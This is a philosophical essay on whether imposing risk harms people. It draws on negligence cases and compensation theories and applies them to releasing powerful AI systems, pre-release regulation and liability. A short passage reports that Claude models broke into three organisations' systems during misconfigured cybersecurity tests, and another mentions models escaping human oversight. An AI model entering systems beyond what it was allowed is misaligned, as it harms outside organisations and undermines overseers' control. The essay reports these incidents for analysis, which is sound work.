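Suppose a driver does owe money to a pedestrian whom she endangered without his noticing. If he found out and sued her for negligence, he would almost certainly lose. Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of private wrongs, that deals with carelessness. To win, a claimant must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused him harm. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, trace this harm requirement back to the first English reports of negligence claims in the early nineteenth century, and note that most American states have it too. They quote a US appeals court's remark that speeding "is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". (The second author is Ronen Perry, not the Stephen Perry who argues that risk is not a harm.)

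Target would have no better case than the pedestrian. She woke up unhurt, so she has no claim in negligence. The tort of assault doesn't require an injury, but the victim normally has to notice the threat, and Target was asleep. The state could still prosecute Shooter, for example under New York's law against reckless endangerment.

The harm requirement fits the outcome view, but courts didn't arrive at it by studying well-being. They also have to consider proof, precedent and how many claims they can handle. When a court refuses damages for exposure, it settles only what the law will compensate, so someone who thinks risk is a harm can consistently say that it is one of many harms that go uncompensated.

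### Lost chances of recovery

The rule is hardest to apply when a patient was already ill or injured and a careless doctor made recovery less likely. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, a schoolboy fell from a tree and broke his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and the joint was permanently damaged. The trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that the fall alone had made the damage inevitable, and a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have prevented it. According to e-lawresources' summary of the case, the judge awarded £11,500 for that 25 per cent chance, which implies a value of £46,000 for the whole injury.

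In 1987 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously reversed the decision. Either enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint or they hadn't. Courts decide such questions about the past on the balance of probability, treating whatever is more likely than not as certain. The vessels had probably not survived, so in law the hospital could not have saved the joint. By the same rule, if the percentages had been the other way round, the boy would have received the full £46,000 rather than three quarters of it.

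The House of Lords returned to the question in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was only fatty tissue. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Statistics suggested that 42 out of 100 patients like him would live at least ten more years with prompt treatment, but only 25 with late treatment. Gregg sought compensation for this reduced chance and lost by three votes to two, because he would probably have died within ten years even with prompt treatment.

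Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought that losing a 45 per cent chance of recovery was as real a loss as losing a 55 per cent chance. Under the existing rule, a patient whose doctor reduces his chances from 60 per cent to 40 can get compensation, but one whose chances fall from 40 per cent to nothing cannot. A doctor's duty is to give patients the best chance they can have, so he thought the law should provide a remedy when a doctor negligently reduces it.

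Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, answered that the law assumes "everything has a determinate cause". Something determined how Gregg's cancer would progress, even if doctors couldn't identify it, and the percentages reflected only their lack of knowledge. This resembles Stephen Perry's argument that a full enough description of the facts leaves no risk.

But courts sometimes award damages for lost chances. In a 1911 case, a woman won damages because the organisers of a beauty contest had wrongly deprived her of her chance to compete for a prize. Clients can also sue a solicitor who misses a deadline and so loses them the chance to win a lawsuit. Lord Hoffmann said that most such cases involve money, where a chance can be a kind of property, like a lottery ticket. He added that many depend on what another person would have decided, and the law treats people as free to choose. He admitted that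 the distinctions courts draw between lost chances rest partly on policy. Policy also mattered in Gregg's case, since compensating people for every lost chance would have had enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, and the majority thought Parliament should decide whether to make such a change.

The determinist argument seems to me the weaker of the two. It shows at most that Gregg may have lost nothing, and a court that doesn't know whether he lost anything still has to decide who should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. Imagine 100 patients in his position. If the delay saves nobody, 17 of them will die early because of it, but nobody can say which 17. Under the majority's rule, the negligent doctors pay nothing. If they paid each patient 17 per cent of full damages, they would pay the right total, but most of the money would go to people who had lost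 nothing, and the 17 would get far too little. Lord Nicholls accepted the logic of this objection but still rejected it, partly because the doctor's negligence had made it impossible to know what prompt treatment would have done.

This argument for paying the patients doesn't assume that a reduced chance is itself a harm, since the payments could just be a rough way to make doctors answer for 17 early deaths. American courts have widely accepted claims for lost chances of recovery, but Adar and Perry report that scholars disagree about why. Some think the courts have recognised a new kind of harm, while others think they have relaxed the rules for proving who caused a harm the law already recognised.

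Hotson and Gregg had both suffered more than a risk of harm. Hotson was already disabled when he sued, and Gregg's cancer had spread and come back after treatment. Even Lord Nicholls wanted to limit such claims to patients who were ill or injured before the doctor's mistake. He said his approach would not help people negligently exposed to a substance that might make them ill years later.

### Terrorist alerts that nobody read

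*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, comes closer to pure risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had labelled 8,185 people in its files as potential terrorists. During the period the lawsuit covered, it sent reports containing the label to third parties, such as lenders, for only 1,853 of those people. For the other 6,332, the label stayed in TransUnion's files.

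To sue in a US federal court, a claimant must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The appeals court had ruled that all 8,185 people in the group had standing because they had "suffered a material risk of harm" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2021). The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (Class Defense Blog, 2021) explains that the majority thought telling a third party that someone might be a terrorist was similar enough to defamation, so the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent out had standing. The other 6,332 did not. The risk that TransUnion might send out their reports later wasn't enough for a damages claim, and they hadn't shown that this risk had harmed them in some other way, such as by making them spend money to prevent it.

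The 6,332 were in something like Target's position, since TransUnion had put them in danger of a serious harm that didn't happen. But the Court was deciding which lawsuits the Constitution allows federal courts to hear, not whether a false label in a file makes a person's life go worse. Justice Thomas, in a dissent joined by three other justices, argued from how courts had historically treated injuries to private rights, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation. On that kind of view, TransUnion could have violated the rights of all 8,185 people whether or not it left them worse off. So someone who thinks risk is never a harm could agree with either side, depending on whether they think a wrong without any loss should be enough to bring a case.

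### Paying for medical tests

People exposed to a dangerous substance often need regular check-ups for years, even if they feel well. Michael Buckley was a pipe fitter whose employer, an American railway, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms but sued for the distress of fearing cancer and for the cost of medical monitoring. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997.

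State courts have disagreed about whether defendants must pay for medical monitoring of people they exposed to a risk. The supreme courts of New Jersey (1987) and California (1993) held that they may have to in some circumstances. In 2008, Oregon's supreme court rejected such a claim from a smoker who sued Philip Morris because cigarettes had increased her risk of lung cancer. It held that a threat of future illness was not enough for a negligence claim, and that the cost of monitoring was a purely economic loss that she couldn't recover.

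A court can order payment for check-ups without accepting that risk is a harm. The bill for a scan is a loss that results from the exposure, just as the price of a lock would have been if Shooter had confessed. This reasoning is harder to apply when someone can't afford the scan and so hasn't spent anything yet. The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, whose view Adar and Perry describe, suggest treating this as a duty to rescue. The law generally doesn't require people to help strangers, but it makes an exception for someone who created the danger. A man who carelessly knocks a swimmer into a river must throw her a rope without waiting to see whether she drowns. Paying for tests that could catch a cancer early is similar help.

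This seems the best reason to make companies pay for monitoring, but it doesn't seem to cover tests for untreatable diseases. Those tests don't rescue anyone, though patients may still want to know the results. The same reasoning doesn't support paying people for exposure once the danger has passed.

### Four ways to pay for a risk

McCarthy thinks that people who infringe someone's right against risk generally owe that person compensation. That sounds as if courts should be awarding damages for every near miss. Handfield and Pisciotta explain why it doesn't have to mean that. They set out three rules that McCarthy suggests and add a fourth of their own:

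- Under the Direct Payment rule, anyone who imposes a risk pays the expected cost to the person exposed, whatever happens later. For a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, the payment is $10.
- Under the Natural Lottery rule, the person who imposes the risk pays nothing unless the harm occurs, and then pays for all of it.
- Under the Risk Proportionality rule, someone who imposes a risk also pays only if the harm occurs, but pays a share that matches their contribution to the total risk.
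- Under the Hybrid rule, everyone who imposes a risk is liable for its expected cost, but the money goes to people who actually suffer harm, whoever caused it.

On McCarthy's view, the Natural Lottery rule gives even a person who escapes harm a guarantee of repayment, though it looks like ordinary negligence law and seems to give that person nothing. Suppose someone's carelessness exposes a man to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100, and the careless person is certain to repay any loss. The man will end up with as much money as he would have had anyway. His prospects are no worse, so there is nothing left to compensate, and an extra $10 would leave him better off than if nobody had put him at risk.

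If this is right, negligence law already compensates people for many risks without paying them for the exposure itself. But the argument works only if the careless person will be able to pay. If that person has an even chance of being bankrupt when the claim arrives, the guarantee covers only half the expected loss, and the man is still $5 worse off in expectation. A similar gap would exist if a large company, such as an AI developer, had a product that could do more damage than the company could pay for.

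A guarantee is also of little use if the injured person can't prove who caused the injury. Handfield and Pisciotta imagine a company that carelessly exposes people to a carcinogen, raising their chance of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent. Out of 1,000 people exposed, about 150 will get cancer, 50 of them because of the company. Each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the company caused their cancer, so they would all lose under the balance of probabilities standard. Under the Risk Proportionality rule, the company would pay a third of each person's loss, which adds up to the full cost of 50 cancers.

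The Hybrid rule reduces the role of luck in determining who pays. In one example, ten people drive cars, and each imposes a 5 per cent risk of injury on each of the other nine. An injury costs $200, so each risk has an expected cost of $10, and each driver is liable for nine payments of $10. Two equally careless drivers are therefore equally liable, even if only one of them hits somebody. If somebody is hurt, the drivers' contributions pay the injured person the full $200. Together the drivers are liable for up to $900, which would cover the four or five injuries expected on average. But seven injuries in a year would cost $1,400, which is $500 more than the drivers owe, so a real scheme would need reserves.

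In most cases there are good practical reasons to prefer the Natural Lottery rule. The other three rules require a court or agency to work out how much risk each person imposed, which is often very difficult. Under the Natural Lottery rule, the court or agency only has to find out who was hurt and who hurt them.

### When the risk is of death

The guarantee fails when the threatened harm is death, because nobody can compensate a dead person. In another of Handfield and Pisciotta's cases, which they take from McCarthy, medical scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor, Jones, to radiation. The radiation slightly increases her chance of getting an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. If the court waits and she falls ill, no sum will make up for it. A payment to her family after her death would help them but would not improve her own prospects.

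Before the accident, though, Jones might have accepted the same small risk for a reasonable fee. Handfield and Pisciotta therefore suggest that the scientists pay her that amount now. At the US transport department's rate of $14.2 million per death, the payment would be $1,420 if the extra risk were one in 10,000. They admit that buying the right to expose someone may differ from paying for it afterwards. Jones never had the chance to refuse, so she might reasonably want more.

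In hindsight, the payment will look too large if Jones stays well and too small if she dies of cancer. But $1,420 is fair given what everyone knows at the time, and she can spend it while she is alive. On those grounds, someone who holds the outcome view can support it as an advance payment for a loss that she may suffer later.

This reasoning doesn't extend to Target. By the next morning, she has survived and her prospects are as good as they were before the game. Under the Direct Payment rule, Shooter would owe her about $2.4 million for the one-in-six risk, at the transport department's rate. It might be right to make Shooter pay a large sum, but it is hard to say what Target would be receiving it for unless the exposure itself had harmed her. The Direct Payment rule is much more convincing before the outcome is known than after.

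### Ripstein's objection

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that theories of this kind can't explain two basic features of negligence law. Liability depends on carelessness, even though careful people impose risks too, and the amount of damages depends on the victim's loss, not on the size of the risk.

Handfield and Pisciotta answer the second point with the Natural Lottery rule. If a guarantee of full payment for any injury compensates people for the risk, the payment has to match the injury. This is a good reply, at least for injuries that money can make up for.

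Handfield and Pisciotta's answer to the first point is less satisfying. They note that it is often unclear who is imposing a risk on whom. If a hang-glider plans to land in a field where people sometimes walk, we could say that the hang-glider endangers the walkers, or that the walkers endanger themselves by going there. We need some baseline, and they propose the law's own standard of care. By that standard, nobody counts as imposing a risk if everyone is careful, and if only one person is careless, all the additional risk is that person's doing.

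Handfield and Pisciotta admit that this is something of a legal fiction. It makes the theory fit the law but gives up much of McCarthy's original idea, on which even justified risks infringe a right. A careful driver can still kill someone, and declining to call her risk a risk doesn't explain why she owes nothing for it. Handfield and Pisciotta could say that everybody has agreed to live with her risk, but then the explanation would rest mostly on fairness.

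Ripstein also says that when courts do seem to compensate people for risks, "the harm is not in the risk, but in the loss of a chance". Handfield and Pisciotta see no difference between the two. If someone burns a lottery ticket, we can say that its owner lost a chance of winning or that she was at risk of not getting a prize she would otherwise have won. Likewise, a person whose chance of cancer rises from 10 to 15 per cent has lost some of her chance of staying healthy. They seem right that both descriptions fit the same event, so calling it a loss doesn't show that it is an injury, even if it makes it sound more like one.

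In the 1948 Californian case *Summers v. Tice*, two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit him, but he couldn't prove which. The court left each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury, rather than making them pay for the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta largely concede to Ripstein that this is still liability for causing harm, and that the ordinary account probably describes the law better than McCarthy's does. But shifting the burden of proof can't help Jones, because nobody yet knows whether she will be injured. They claim that McCarthy's theory gives us a reason to change the law in cases like hers.

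### Making carelessness a wrong in itself

Adar and Perry go much further, proposing to abolish the harm requirement so that people could sue anyone who exposed them to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. They don't think that risk is a harm, and call it "highly dubious" that mere exposure can worsen someone's condition. They think scholars who describe risk as harm do so only because the law requires harm, and that it would be simpler to drop the requirement.

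Their main argument is that negligence law contradicts itself. Drivers have a duty to take reasonable care, and a driver who ignores a red light breaches it even if she hits nobody. Yet if she hits nobody, the law treats her as if she had done the other road users no wrong. Many other torts don't require proof of material loss. For example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, and a person can sue for false imprisonment or libel on the same basis.

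One could reply that the law can consistently recognise a wrong without letting its victim sue. The police can fine the driver for running the light, and the law may have good reasons to leave the matter there. Goldberg and Zipursky suggest one such reason, that people need some room to act without constantly facing lawsuits. Adar and Perry answer that the standard of reasonable care already allows for people's freedom, so nobody needs extra freedom to be careless. That is a fair answer about what people may do, but it doesn't show that a lawsuit is the best response whenever someone is careless.

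Because compensation requires a loss, Adar and Perry don't propose compensating people for exposure. They suggest other remedies:

- An injunction, a court order to stop the dangerous activity or take precautions, would have been the most useful remedy for Buckley while he was still working with asbestos.
- Nominal damages are a token sum that acknowledges that the defendant violated the claimant's rights.
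- Punitive damages punish outrageous conduct.
- Disgorgement makes defendants hand over what they gained, such as the money they saved by not buying safety equipment.
- Risk-based damages would equal the expected harm. They are meant to deter, and Adar and Perry recommend caution about them.

Punitive damages would fit Shooter's case well. Target could sue over what Shooter did, and the court could base the amount on how badly Shooter behaved, without having to find that Target had lost anything. An injunction would help Target only if Shooter were likely to play again.

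The most obvious practical objection is that there would be too many claims. If a careless act exposes people to a one per cent risk, about a hundred people could sue for every one who gets hurt. Adar and Perry expect far fewer claims than that. Most people never learn of the risks they have run, and those who do seldom want the trouble of suing when they are unhurt. Where a factory endangers a whole town, a single injunction would protect everyone. Adar and Perry are probably right, but then the new right would do little for most victims of pure risk, who are unhurt and so usually don't know they were exposed.

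Another objection is that defendants would pay too much. If a defendant imposes a one-in-ten risk of a $100 loss, the expected harm is $10. But if the victim could collect $10 for the risk and another $100 for any injury that followed, the defendant's expected payment would be $20. Subtracting the $10 from the later payment would reduce this only to $19. The same double counting arises when we add risk harm to outcome harm, and there too it hardly helps to count the risk harm as part of the injury when the injury occurs.

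Adar and Perry reply that careful people would have nothing to fear, since only careless ones would have to pay. But courts make mistakes. Suppose a precaution would cost $150 and prevent a loss of $100 that would otherwise be sure to happen. The precaution isn't worth taking, and skipping it isn't negligent on the usual economic test. If a company expects courts to find it negligent anyway, it will still prefer to pay the $100. If the expected bill doubles to $200, it will spend $150 to prevent a loss of $100.

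If a company pays thousands of healthy people for their exposure and then goes bankrupt, there may also be nothing left for the few who later fall ill. Injunctions avoid this problem because the company pays only for reasonable precautions.

To prevent double payment, Adar and Perry suggest letting people sue over either the risk or the injury, but not both. They admit that this might seem harsh. If Jones accepted $1,420 for the radiation and then developed cancer, she could claim nothing more. If she waited, she might run out of time to sue, because the time limit for suing over the exposure would presumably start on the day of the accident, perhaps decades before she had any symptoms. Courts could suspend the time limit until an illness appears, as some already do.

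## Releasing AI systems that may cause harm

A company that releases a powerful AI system may endanger far more people than a careless driver does. It may put a whole country at risk, including people who will never use the system and would have refused the risk if asked.

Suppose a developer releases a system of this kind in a country of 100 million people. On the best available evidence, there is a one-in-100,000 chance that within a year the system will cause a disaster that kills a million people at random, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon. Nobody asks the public. The year passes without a disaster, and the developer shuts the system down for good. Rosa, who lives there, never hears about any of it.

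Rosa's risk of dying was one in ten million. Across the country, the release would kill ten people on average, although there was a 99.999 per cent chance that it would kill nobody. For Rosa this was a pure risk. Some of her neighbours read about the system and lost sleep, so for them it wasn't, but we can set their fear aside, just as we can set aside the distress Target would have felt if Shooter had confessed.

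Few philosophers seem to have applied the debate about pure risk to AI, so we mostly have to work out for ourselves what each view implies about Rosa.

### Whether the release harmed Rosa

On the outcome view, the release did Rosa no harm, though it may have wronged her.

The expected-welfare view implies that her prospects got worse. If she had forty good years ahead of her, a one-in-ten-million chance of death shortened her expected life by about two minutes. For 100 million people like her, that adds up to 400 years, or ten lives. But we also have to count the system's likely benefits to her. If it made researchers slightly more likely to find a cure for a disease she will one day have, it may have added more than two minutes to her expected life, in which case the release benefited her on balance even though it endangered her. In any case, she regained the two minutes once the system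 was gone.

On Finkelstein's view, the release harmed people who wanted not to be at risk, but not those who were happy to accept the risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll that gives some evidence of what people want. It found that American voters want their next president to back an AI slowdown. But people who want a slowdown presumably want it because of what AI might do to them, so their desire is derivative, and the objection to counting Target's desire applies to theirs too.

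To show that the release harmed Rosa, Oberdiek would have to name an option that she lost. But she could have done hardly anything that year to make herself safer, so the release was more like the surgeon's sponge than the trap. Oberdiek's other idea, that people who impose risks claim authority over the lives of others, fits much better. The developer decided on behalf of 100 million people that the chance was worth taking. But it could claim that authority without making any of them worse off.

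For Lazar, it matters how the disaster would have happened. If it required a terrorist, Rosa was relying on luck to escape a wrongful harm, so she was insecure. If it would have been an accident that no reasonable developer could have prevented, it might not have been a wrongful harm, and then the same chance of death would not have made her insecure. The rotten beam case raises the same difficulty, and with AI it could be hard even to tell which kind of danger someone was in.

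Placani's argument doesn't cover the release, because the developer didn't intend anyone to die. It might be extended to a reckless developer. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous systems, but only one ran safety tests. The company that skipped the tests showed the public less respect. If disrespect harms people, that company harmed Rosa, even though her chance of dying was the same with either system.

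### What other developers would have done

Shooter was the only person in the house with a revolver, but several companies are building powerful AI. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous system the same week, Rosa would have been in just as much danger without this developer's release, so it is hard to say on the counterfactual account how the release left her worse off.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, because competitors adopt its safety methods and better practices. He admits there is a tension, since a company has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

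If Amodei is right about a particular company, its releases may leave people like Rosa safer than they would otherwise be. Several companies could be right about this at once, each making things safer given what the others are doing, although Rosa would be in no danger if none of them existed. The case resembles the two fires that merged in Wisconsin. Most people think that a man who starts such a fire is responsible for it, so a developer can't excuse itself just by pointing to its rivals. It needs to show that it reduced the danger, which is much harder than showing that someone else would have caused it.

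### Where the figure comes from

The revolver's odds follow from its six chambers, but the AI system's figure of one in 100,000 is only stipulated. For a real release, there is no long record of similar systems in which to count disasters, and a new system may differ from earlier ones in exactly the ways that make it dangerous. If a risk harms people only when it is a relative frequency, as Finkelstein's view seems to require, it is unclear whether there was any such risk in Rosa's case or how large it was.

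Amodei thinks it was a mistake to imagine building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, as people once did. The risk, in Amodei's view, depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how they test them, and whether they hold the model back when something looks wrong. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible for risks they could have removed. But the size of the remaining risk is still uncertain, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

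Events in 2026 provided some real frequencies, though not for disasters. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, Irregular. In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model tries to break into another machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic explained in a later assessment that a misconfiguration had left the models online.

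The models did enter other people's systems, so these were not pure risks. Even if a model had changed nothing, the organisation would have had grounds for complaint, just as a householder would if a stranger came in and sat in the kitchen. It would presumably also have had to spend time finding out what the model had done.

Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but the rate depends on the reference class. It was presumably higher among runs with the faulty set-up, and it was lower among all the tests Anthropic has ever run, including those with no possible route to the internet. None of these rates is the single correct measure of the risk that the tests imposed on the rest of the world.

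The other runs may be closer to Rosa's case. During some of them, a model probably could have broken into organisations but didn't, and those organisations still don't know it. The people running the tests thought nobody outside was in danger, like the actor who believed the stage pistol was empty. An investigation would need to establish whether they had checked as carefully as the actor did. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent one.

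The incidents also show that a system can put people at risk before its release. If exposure to risk is a harm, Rosa may have suffered some of that harm months earlier, while the developer was still testing the system.

### Whether Rosa has a complaint

On McCarthy's view, the release very slightly infringed the rights of 100 million people, and was permissible if it did enough good. At the US transport department's rate of $14.2 million per death, ten expected deaths come to $142 million. Even if the benefits had to be twice the expected harm, they would need to be only $284 million, which a successful AI product could easily provide. But much of that benefit might go to the developer and its customers. Hansson would ask whether the practice of releasing such systems also works to Rosa's advantage and is fair to her.

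Other constraints give different answers. Under a rule that excludes any risk below one in a million, Rosa's risk would not count, despite the ten expected deaths. Contractualists who judge by each person's prospects would find her objection very weak, while those who judge by outcomes would have to consider the objections of the million people who would die in a disaster.

Rosa might say that this arithmetic doesn't matter because nobody asked for her consent. But if everyone's consent were required, one person in 100 million could stop a release, just as one person could stop a railway. A more reasonable requirement would be broad public agreement. If people understood the danger and most accepted it for the sake of what AI could do for them, much of the objection to the release would disappear.

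One objection is that Rosa might be in the minority, and a majority can't consent on her behalf. It certainly couldn't consent to Shooter's game. But legislatures authorise railways and power stations that put everyone at some risk, and people who voted against them don't usually think that each passing train violates their rights. Public agreement also addresses the part of Oberdiek's view that best fits the case. If the release was wrong because a company claimed authority over other people's lives, it would help if a body with that authority decided instead.

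In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that we should be less concerned about existential risk, the risk of disasters such as human extinction. Everyone alive today is going to die, and Decker thinks the only plausible way to prevent this is to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what the human mind can. Decker still accepts that some amount of safety is good.

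If this is right, a release might improve Rosa's prospects even if the danger were far greater than one in ten million. But it doesn't follow that the developer may take the gamble for her. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good. The gamble is also better for some people than for others. An eighty-year-old man has few years to lose and perhaps a great deal to gain, whereas a healthy twenty-year-old woman could wait for a safer system.

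Decker's argument also concerns only people who are already alive. If a disaster killed everybody, there would be no later generations, and many people think this would be a large part of why it was bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, examines whether and why such an extinction would be bad. Knowing how bad it would be doesn't settle whether a near miss harms anyone. On the counterfactual account, it is difficult to see how even extinction could harm people who would never exist, since they would not be there to be worse off. A risk of extinction would therefore hardly harm them either, so anyone who objects to the release for their sake needs a reason other than harm.

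### Rules that apply before release

Some companies already limit these risks themselves. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident prompted the delay.

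We may never learn whether the release pause prevents any harm. If the models would have been harmless, then on the outcome view the pause prevents no harm and delays people's access to useful tools. It could still be the right decision, just as it is right to stop at a level crossing even if no train turns out to be coming. Someone who thinks exposure to risk is itself a harm can add that the pause spares everyone that harm even if the models would have been safe. But the chance of disaster already gave the company enough reason to pause.

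Congress is considering rules that would not leave such decisions to the companies. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before it in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

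Amodei's proposals are broadly similar. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that they include mandatory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses. The government would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, an official in Rosa's government would have had to weigh the system's benefits against ten expected deaths and the very uneven way they might occur. The official could have refused the release without assuming that it would harm Rosa even if all went well. Advocates of such rules don't seem to assume this either. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before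 deployment, citing the danger of catastrophe and incidents in which models had escaped human oversight.

Punishing a developer that releases a system without approval is a little harder to justify if nothing goes wrong. Jacobs, one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the act includes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A penalty for an unapproved but harmless release would be like a fine for driving through a red light on an empty road. The reason for it is that developers who skip the tests will sometimes release something terrible, and a penalty after the harm would come too late.

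Rules of this kind have drawbacks that rules about compensation avoid. An overly cautious official may keep a safe and useful system from millions of people, and nobody will be able to prove it was a mistake. Congress may also be too slow. Hashim and colleagues point out that, apart from the emergency power, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

### Making developers pay for harm

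The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, let people bring product liability claims when a system causes harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would go further by making developers of the most advanced systems strictly liable, so an injured person wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless. People would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, which would help those who fall ill long after an exposure.

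None of these rules would give Rosa anything, because the system never did anything to her. Depending on its final wording, the liability provision in the SAFE AI Act could still cover some cases without obvious harm. If an "action" against a third party were enough for liability, a company could sue over a model that entered its computers without changing anything on them.

Strict liability fits McCarthy's view better than negligence does, because it makes even careful developers pay for the injuries they cause. Everyone they endanger then has the guarantee of compensation that McCarthy's theory requires.

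The guarantee fails in the largest disasters, which matter most. At $14.2 million each, a million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, and a developer with $100 billion would run out of money after about 7,000 deaths. In the magazine Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what would bankrupt it. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no courts to order payment.

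### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could feasibly pay compensation. Weil proposes that when something smaller goes wrong, courts add punitive damages to the compensation for that harm, so that developers also pay for the risk of a catastrophe. Weil explains the idea at length in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

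A simplified version of the calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that Rosa's developer also ran a one-in-a-hundred risk that the system would shut down a hospital's computers and cause losses of $20 million. Ordinary law would make the developer pay the $20 million if that happened, and would in practice ignore the catastrophe. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $142 million, and the court gets a chance to charge for it only one time in a hundred. So the punitive damages for the hospital incident would have to be

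$142 million ÷ 0.01 = $14.2 billion

Before the release, the developer would face a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $14.2 billion. Its expected payment would equal the expected cost of the catastrophe, so the developer would have a strong financial reason to make the system safer.

In the case as described, there was no hospital incident either, so the developer pays nothing. This is consistent with the scheme's purpose, which is to influence the developer before the release. The scheme also doesn't depend on the claim that the danger harmed Rosa, and that claim would make the payments harder to explain. If the $14.2 billion were compensation for exposure, it should go to the 100 million people exposed, but in an ordinary lawsuit the hospital would collect it.

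A developer might also reduce its bill without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it adds a filter that recognises hospital computers, which cuts the chance of that incident to one in a thousand but does nothing about biological weapons. If the punitive damages stay at $14.2 billion, their expected cost falls from $142 million to $14.2 million. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate such warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil suggests giving heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. Damages would be high for an incident that the developer could have prevented only by making the system safer in general, and lower for one that a simple filter would have stopped.

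This is a sensible answer, but a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it would have been, and how closely the incident before the court was connected to it. A tenfold error in the first estimate alone would change damages of $14.2 billion to $142 billion or $1.42 billion. Regulators need similar estimates, but unlike a court, which has to name a sum, they can demand more testing when they are unsure.

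Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should play a smaller part, mostly filling gaps until the government has proper regulation in place. Liability has the advantage of letting developers, who usually know most about their own systems, decide which precautions to take. But it works only on developers who expect to be caught and can pay. Lawmakers can use both liability and regulation, as the SAFE AI Act does.

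### What insurance would measure

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, the required cover would grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers that might have to pay have reason to inspect developers' precautions and charge careless developers more, so the requirement could encourage precautions even if nothing ever goes wrong.

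But the premium would be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose no insurer will sell a policy that pays out more than $10 billion. The insurer's expected payment for Rosa's catastrophe is then one hundred-thousandth of that, or $100,000, although the expected loss is $142 million. If the harm of exposure were what an insurer would charge for it, Rosa's share would be a tenth of a cent instead of $1.42. Her chance of dying would stay the same if insurers doubled the limit or excluded AI catastrophes altogether, yet the harm to her would double in the first case, and in the second there would be no price from which to work it out.

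### Whether a ban needs risk harm

The proposals for approval and liability don't depend on the premise that exposure is a harm, and only a rule that paid Rosa her $1.42 clearly would. But the AI case supports one argument for that premise that Roulette doesn't. A follower of Mill can defend a ban on Russian roulette on the grounds that it will save lives. If companies release only a few dozen systems as dangerous as the one in Rosa's country, though, banning them will almost certainly save nobody. If exposure were itself a harm, every one of these releases would do harm that the state could prevent.

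Mill's followers can reply more simply that a law can be justified by the harm it guards against, even if that harm would probably never have happened without the law. A town may forbid a fireworks factory next to a school even if the factory would most likely have stood there for a century without an explosion. In *On Liberty*, Mill himself allowed society to interfere where there was definite damage or "a definite risk of damage". It is harder to judge whether a risk is definite when nobody can agree whether the chance of harm is one in 100,000 or one in a thousand.
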